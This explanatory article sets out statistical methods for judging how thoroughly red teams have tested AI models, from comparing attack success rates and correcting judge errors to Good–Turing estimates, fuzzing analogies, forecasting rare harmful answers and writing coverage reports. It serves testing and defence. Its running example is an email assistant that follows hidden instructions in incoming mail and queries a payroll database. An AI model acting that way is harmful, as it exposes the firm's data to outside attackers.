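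The totals don't show what share of possible attacks the campaign reached. Dreadnode's catalogue has at least 45 types of attack and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, such as translating it or wrapping it in a role-play. That makes 20,250 pairings, though some make no sense. The campaign used three types of attack, each either alone or with one of four transformations, so it tried at most 15 pairings, or about 0.07%. That percentage covers only one company's catalogue, and Dheekonda and colleagues write that no fixed catalogue can claim complete coverage.

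### When can two success rates be compared?

Developers often use attack success rates to argue that a new model is safer than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such comparisons are unsound. Two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate validly measures its quantity. Researchers who test AI often make a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

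One study, for example, reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method took 392 answers to each harmful request and counted a success if the best of them succeeded, while the older method took only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The new method could therefore have scored far higher without being any better per attempt.

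Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to an older Llama model, 50 times each and with its randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised methods reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. A method that does no better than repeating the request adds little to what an attacker can already do.

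The choice of goals can also distort a comparison. One widely used set of "harmful" requests includes ten on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, and that seven were borderline. A model that answers the other requests may be more useful than one that refuses them, but it gets a worse score.

Then there is the judge, usually another AI model. If attacks really succeed with probability α, the expected measured rate is:

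(share of successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. A team could estimate these error rates by checking enough answers by hand, then correct for them. For the first system, (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) gives the true rate of 50%.

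Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each method of attack. They exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because it doesn't need a rate.

Even a valid attack success rate doesn't measure coverage. If a developer trains a model to refuse 68 known requests, the attack success rate on those requests may fall to zero while every other attack works as well as before.

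### Four possible denominators

To claim coverage, a red team has to state what it is covering a share of. There are at least four options:

| Denominator | What full coverage would mean | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A list of harms | The team has tried to cause every harm on the list | Harms that nobody listed |
| A list of techniques | The team has used every technique on the list | New techniques, and known ones in new combinations |
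| Interactions between factors | The team has tried every setting of every small group of factors | Factors and values missing from the list |
| The behaviour of a stated attacker | Nothing this attacker would try could still surprise the team | Attackers who behave differently |

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes coverage as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". It gives two reasons why a developer's own list of harms may fall short. Developers tend to use their own categories instead of ones that users would name, and general lists may not suit the place where people will use the system. In one public exercise, for example, participants tried to make a film and television assistant reveal spoilers, which few general lists of AI harms would include. Another exercise looked for bias across nine countries and languages. Inviting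 more people makes the list longer, but a harm still counts as covered after one weak attempt to cause it.

Lists of techniques have the opposite weakness, because a team can use all 45 types of attack on a single goal and learn little about other goals.

Counting interactions deals with part of this problem. The Llama Scout campaign had 68 goals, three types of attack and five options for transforming the prompt, which make 1,020 possible triples. Its 674 attacks covered at most 66% of these. They could have covered every pair, since a covering array would need only 340 attacks, but the published totals don't show whether they did.

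The last option, a stated attacker, comes closest to what the payroll firm wants to know. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt the structured threat modelling that older cyber red teams use to set out who might attack and how. In a review they cite of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software, and none of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. At the payroll firm, both kinds of team could therefore miss an email that makes the assistant query the database. Testing each AI model alone can also miss harm that arises only when people use several models together.

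However, descriptions of attackers go out of date. For example, a team that modelled a thief without AI tools would have ignored the slow route through the office printer.

### Estimating what the tests missed

Nobody can list everything an attacker might try, but a red team whose trials resemble the attacker's can estimate how often further trials would reveal something new.

Suppose the payroll firm's red team runs 500 trials against the email assistant and finds 49 types of failure, 15 of which appear exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next trial will show a new type as 15/500, or 3%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

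It works because the order of the trials is arbitrary, so any of the 500 could have come last. The last trial shows a new type only if no other trial shows that type, and this is true of 15 of the 500.

The 3% is itself uncertain. If five of the other types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the true chance between about 1% and 5%. A guarantee that holds whatever the pattern of failures is much weaker. According to a result by McAllester and Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, the estimate from N trials is within

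1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 500 trials and 95% confidence, that is 23 percentage points either way, so the guarantee only rules out a chance above 26%. Getting it down to one percentage point would take about 257,000 trials.

When a team finds no failures, Good–Turing gives an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. The *rule of three* is more useful here. After n trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 3/n. After 500 clean trials, the limit is 0.6%. If the chance were really 0.6%, 500 trials would all be clean only about 5% of the time. Software testers use this rule too, as *MC^2* (2022) notes.

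With a limit of 0.6%, an assistant that reads 100,000 emails a year could still fail on 600 of them. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the team would need three million trials without a failure.

### Stopping at a lucky moment

Red teams rarely set the number of trials in advance. They test for a while, look at the results and decide whether to continue. If they stop as soon as the estimate falls below a target, they will sometimes stop because of luck.

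*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on the chance that a trial will reveal a new type of failure, and the limit remains valid however often the team checks it. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on every trial that no new type will appear. The gambler's money grows by 3% after each trial without a new type and falls by 97% after each trial with one. If the chance of a new type is 3% or more, these bets make no profit on average, and the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So if the money reaches $20, the team can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 3%.

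At 3% a trial, this takes 102 consecutive trials with nothing new, about the same as under the rule of three. Finding a single new type near the start would lose the gambler nearly all the money, so the full method splits the money among bets of many sizes that begin at different times. That way, early discoveries don't wipe out every bet.

On records of real sessions with AI coding agents, this method gave tighter limits than one based on Good–Turing, even when the Good–Turing limit made no allowance for repeated checking. Li and colleagues also offer a practical definition of a new failure as one that developers' existing fixes would not have dealt with. By that standard, 50 rewordings of one malicious email count as one type if a single fix stops them all.

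### Program paths as species

Marcel Böhme, a software researcher, had already applied such estimates to *fuzzers*, programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that cause a fault. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk was allowable, so the individual researcher decided, mostly from experience.

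Böhme (*STADS*, 2018) treats the problem as one ecologists face when they sample insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Each input is like an insect, and the path it takes through the program is like its species. An input that crashes the program counts as a different species from one that follows the same path safely.

In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested software that reads JPEG images:

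| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

Because no input had crashed the program, the first crash would have to follow a new path. The chance that the next input follows a new path is therefore also an estimated upper limit on the chance that it crashes the program.

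The share of paths found comes from a second estimate, Chao1. If f₁ paths have been seen once and f₂ have been seen twice, roughly f₁²/(2f₂) paths remain unseen. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, which gives about 1,427 unseen paths and a total of 6,371. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later total is right, the early one was too high, and AFL had already found about 91% of the paths after 12 hours.

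For the payroll firm's 500 trials, with 15 types seen once and five seen twice, the same formula gives an estimate of about 22 unseen types. The next trial has an estimated 3% chance of showing a new type, yet about 31% of all the types (22 of 71) haven't been seen. The 3% is useful to a firm worried about ordinary accidents, but the 22 matters more to a patient thief looking for any one failure that the firm hasn't repaired.

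### Attackers who search differently

Böhme states that the statistical claims about AFL hold only for inputs that AFL could generate. They also hold only for faults that the testers' software can recognise. A tool that detects memory errors won't notice an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers.

The estimate also depends on the mix of trials. Suppose 490 of the red team's 500 trials were ordinary emails and ten were emails with hidden instructions to the assistant. Of the 15 types seen once, ten came from the ordinary emails and five from those with hidden instructions. The overall estimate of the chance that another trial finds a new type is 3% (15/500). But a thief who sends only emails with hidden instructions would find a new type about half the time (5/10), though ten trials are too few to be sure of that figure.

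Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the trials differ from real use in a known way. But an attacker's mix of attacks is usually unknown, and an attacker who learns which emails work will send more of them. Techniques the red team isn't allowed to use never appear in its trials, so they can't raise the estimate. They also violate the assumption that testers have some chance of finding every attack.

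Learning during the search makes the remaining risk harder to estimate, even without an attacker. Many modern fuzzers note which inputs reach new code and make more like them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimates designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially understate the risk when used on fuzzers that do. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. AI agents that adjust their attacks after each reply probably create the same problem.

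Good–Turing can also overestimate the chance of finding something new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a long, rarely visited branch. After 99 runs, four pieces of code have run exactly once, and the estimated chance is 4%. The 100th run enters the branch and raises the count to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 1,021%. Good–Turing counts the 1,000 or so new pieces as separate discoveries, even though a run that reaches the first will usually reach the rest.

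Their remedy is to count each run that contains something seen only once, no matter how many such things it contains. Three of the 100 runs do, which gives an estimate of 3%. In tests on eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. Red teams should count the same way when one successful attack reveals several kinds of failure, because otherwise a single lucky trial could make the system look far less explored than it is.

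### Forecasting rare answers

A test of 1,000 questions will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000, but companies' AI models answer billions of questions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before anyone sees them.

An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues measure that chance for every question in the test, then track how the highest chances grow as the number of questions increases.

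Some invented numbers illustrate the pattern the method relies on. In a sample of 100 questions, the riskiest has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. In a sample of 1,000, the riskiest has a one in 1,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are −9.2 and −6.9, so asking ten times as many questions multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. If the pattern continues, the logarithm would be −5.2 for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and −3.9 for the riskiest of 100,000, which are chances of about one in 180 and one in 49. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

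Jones and colleagues' main experiments used up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 questions, the figure was 72%. If the forecast were 2%, the true risk would therefore usually be between 0.2% and 20%. This is imprecise, but it may be enough for a developer to conclude that a model isn't ready.

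The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the questions instead of only the riskiest ones, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release the model.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk across many questions can be high even when no single question is very risky.

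Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many questions as they used to make them, so forecasts for billions of questions remain untested. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific answer or keyword, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many repeated samples. More importantly for red teaming, the test questions and the later ones came from the same source. The study didn't include attackers who change their questions after seeing the answers, as real attackers do.

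The method could still help a red team decide how to spend its money. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between many attacks written by a cheap AI model and fewer written by an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

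### What a coverage report should contain

A reader of a coverage report should be able to tell what the red team tried, on whose behalf it was pretending to attack, and how much it probably missed. For the payroll firm's email assistant, a usable report might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The assistant, its mailbox and its access to the payroll database. The team did not test the website or try to deceive staff. |
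| Attacker | An outsider with no password who can send emails, use current AI models and spend $5,000 |
| Effort | 500 trials in three weeks, with $4,000 of AI use |
| Discovery curve | 22, 11, 7, 5 and 4 new types of failure in successive hundreds of trials |
| Estimated unseen share | About 3% of further trials would show a new type; about 31% of types remain unseen |
| Overlap between teams | A second team found 30 types, 20 of which the first team had also found |
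| Retests after repair | Developers repaired 45 of the 49 types. Each repair withstood 60 further attempts. |

The scope should list what the team left out. Otherwise a manager may read "3%" as the chance of any attack on the firm, when the team never tested the forged email to the clerk. The team's budget needs to be comparable to the attacker's, because a team that spent $400 would have learned little about what a thief with $5,000 could do.

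A *discovery curve* shows how quickly new types of failure turn up as testing continues. In the example, the last hundred trials produced four new types, which fits the 3% estimate. The total of 49 types does not show whether the last hundred trials produced four of them or 40. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published lists of language-model errors usually give a final count without the curve. The paper proposes that the number of known types grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this within one fixed use.

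A flat curve can also mean that the testers have run out of ideas. A second team helps to tell the difference. The two teams' results give a capture–recapture estimate of 49 × 30/20, or about 74 types in total, close to the 71 estimated from the first team's trials alone. If the teams had shared only five types, the estimate would have been 294 and the first team's flat curve misleading. The report should also state whether the teams used the same AI tools, since shared tools increase the overlap.

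The figures apply to the system as tested. If the firm later lets the assistant approve payments, the team needs to start a new curve. Repeating the same 500 trials after each major change would also show whether new components are introducing new types of failure faster than before.

A repair should be retested many times, because an AI system that blocks an attack once may allow it the next time. If an attack fails ten times in a row after the repair, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 60 failures in a row, the upper limit is about 5%. Retesting 45 repairs 60 times each would take 2,700 trials, more than five times the original number. The retests should include reworded versions of each attack.

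The four types that developers haven't repaired belong in the report too. Some may have no known repair. For these, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the general class of flaw separately from each way of exploiting it. The firm could then report that it has blocked three emails with hidden instructions, but that the assistant still follows hidden instructions in general.
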